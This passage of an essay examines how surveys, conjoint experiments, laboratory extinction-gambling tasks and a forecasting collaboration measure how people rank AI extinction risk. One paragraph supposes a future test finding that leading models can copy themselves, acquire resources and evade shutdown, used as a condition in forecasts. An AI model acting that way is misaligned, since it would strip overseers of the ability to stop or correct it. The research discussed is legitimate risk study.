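| Deaths averted on average (not shown to participants) | 80,000 | 50,000 |

Because the researchers randomize each feature separately, they can measure the effect of probability with severity and tractability held constant. They can also test the critics' assumption that people multiply these three factors. If people do, making the disaster ten times likelier, ten times deadlier or ten times easier to prevent should affect their choices equally. If they respond strongly to probability but barely respond to the difference between a million deaths and 8 billion, a low ranking of extinction would be much weaker evidence that they think it improbable. The researchers could also vary whether the money is new and whether others already do the work.

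Such an experiment would show how people weigh a probability they are given, but not what they believe about AI. The researchers would also have to ask participants for their own estimates, then check whether each participant's weights and estimates together predict where she ranks extinction.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used the conjoint method to study priorities in AI policy. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical sets of rules. Each set aimed at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. Participants chose rules aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than rules aimed at innovation, a difference about four times as large as the effect of either other feature. The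 preference was weaker in India, and in China it wasn't statistically significant.

People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, as the critics would expect. But the researchers measured perceived risk and didn't vary it, so something else about those people could explain the difference. The experiment also didn't vary how likely a disaster was, how bad it would be or how much the rules would reduce it. When participants rated each proposal separately, even the features they tended to reject scored above the middle of the scale, which suggests that someone can rank an option second and still want it.

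Experiments that vary several things at once are less useful here. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilized them least, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. But losing a job differs from extinction in likelihood, severity, timing and how easily a person can picture it, so we can't tell from the result which difference mattered.

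Psychologists have also simulated extinction in laboratory experiments. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds with extinction risks of 2.5, 5 and 10 percent and decided how much to spend on reducing them. Anyone who drew the extinction outcome lost their entire accumulated bonus. The Extinction Gambling Task, which Harris, Kellen and Singmann helped to develop, varies the loss instead. In one version extinction only stops people from earning more, and in the other it also wipes out what they have earned. Losing a bonus is very different from human extinction, but these tasks show that researchers can control both probability and severity.

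A person's priority ranking may also be simply mistaken, in that it doesn't follow from her own estimates. Suppose humanity faces two independent catastrophes and has a 4 percent chance of surviving the first and a 40 percent chance of surviving the second. Raising the first chance to 9 percent does more good than raising the second to 80 percent, because it brings the overall chance of survival to 3.6 percent rather than 3.2 percent. Participants who had to divide a budget among risks like these gave too little to those with the lowest chance of survival.

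Researchers can also measure tractability by asking respondents for the same probability with and without countermeasures, as Saeri and colleagues did. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures, but only five if practical measures were taken. Including the cost of those measures would give an estimate of e.

### What would change a forecaster's mind

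In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger points out that policymakers rely on implicit forecasts about existential risk but rarely state them. He and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to make these forecasts, and the reasons for them, explicit.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Here "skeptic" means someone who gave a low forecast, not a low ranking. The skeptics had all put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in the institute's earlier tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The concerned participants were AI safety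 researchers and other specialists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

The two sides read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both sides learned to state the other's arguments well, but they hardly converged. The skeptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. (The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.)

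The researchers also asked participants to estimate how likely certain events were by 2030, and how likely catastrophe would be if each one happened. In one such event, METR (an organization that tests AI systems) or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance, but would have raised the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. This is the tenfold increase in the critic's first question, tied to a specific event.

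Another event resembled the question about a method that works. If most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem agreed on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant would have lowered the probability of catastrophe to 2 percent, while the median skeptic would have stayed at 0.1 percent. The skeptics' low estimates didn't depend on such a solution. Many of them thought that killing everyone would be very hard and that 2100 was too soon for it to happen.

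The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being. A critic who asks how likely extinction is should therefore specify a time period.

No single event before 2030 explained much of the disagreement. The METR finding was among the events that explained the most, but knowing its outcome would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. For each group, the most informative event by 2030 was people like themselves changing their minds. With 22 hand-picked participants, these results are weak evidence about skeptics in general.

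Rosenberg and colleagues point out a drawback of conditional forecasts as a diagnostic tool. A forecaster who thinks strict AI laws help may still become more worried if governments pass them, because the laws suggest that something alarming has happened. Most participants seem to have answered this way. To find out whether tractability explains a ranking, a researcher has to ask the forecaster to suppose that a method works and that nothing else has changed.

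The researcher would also have to ask about priority after each condition, because some people with low forecasts were still concerned. One skeptic wrote that 1 percent was a high risk. Another thought policymakers should respond the same way whether the chance that 60 percent of humanity dies is 1 percent or 25 percent. The second skeptic might well say that a tenfold rise wouldn't move the risk up the ranking, because 1 percent was already enough.
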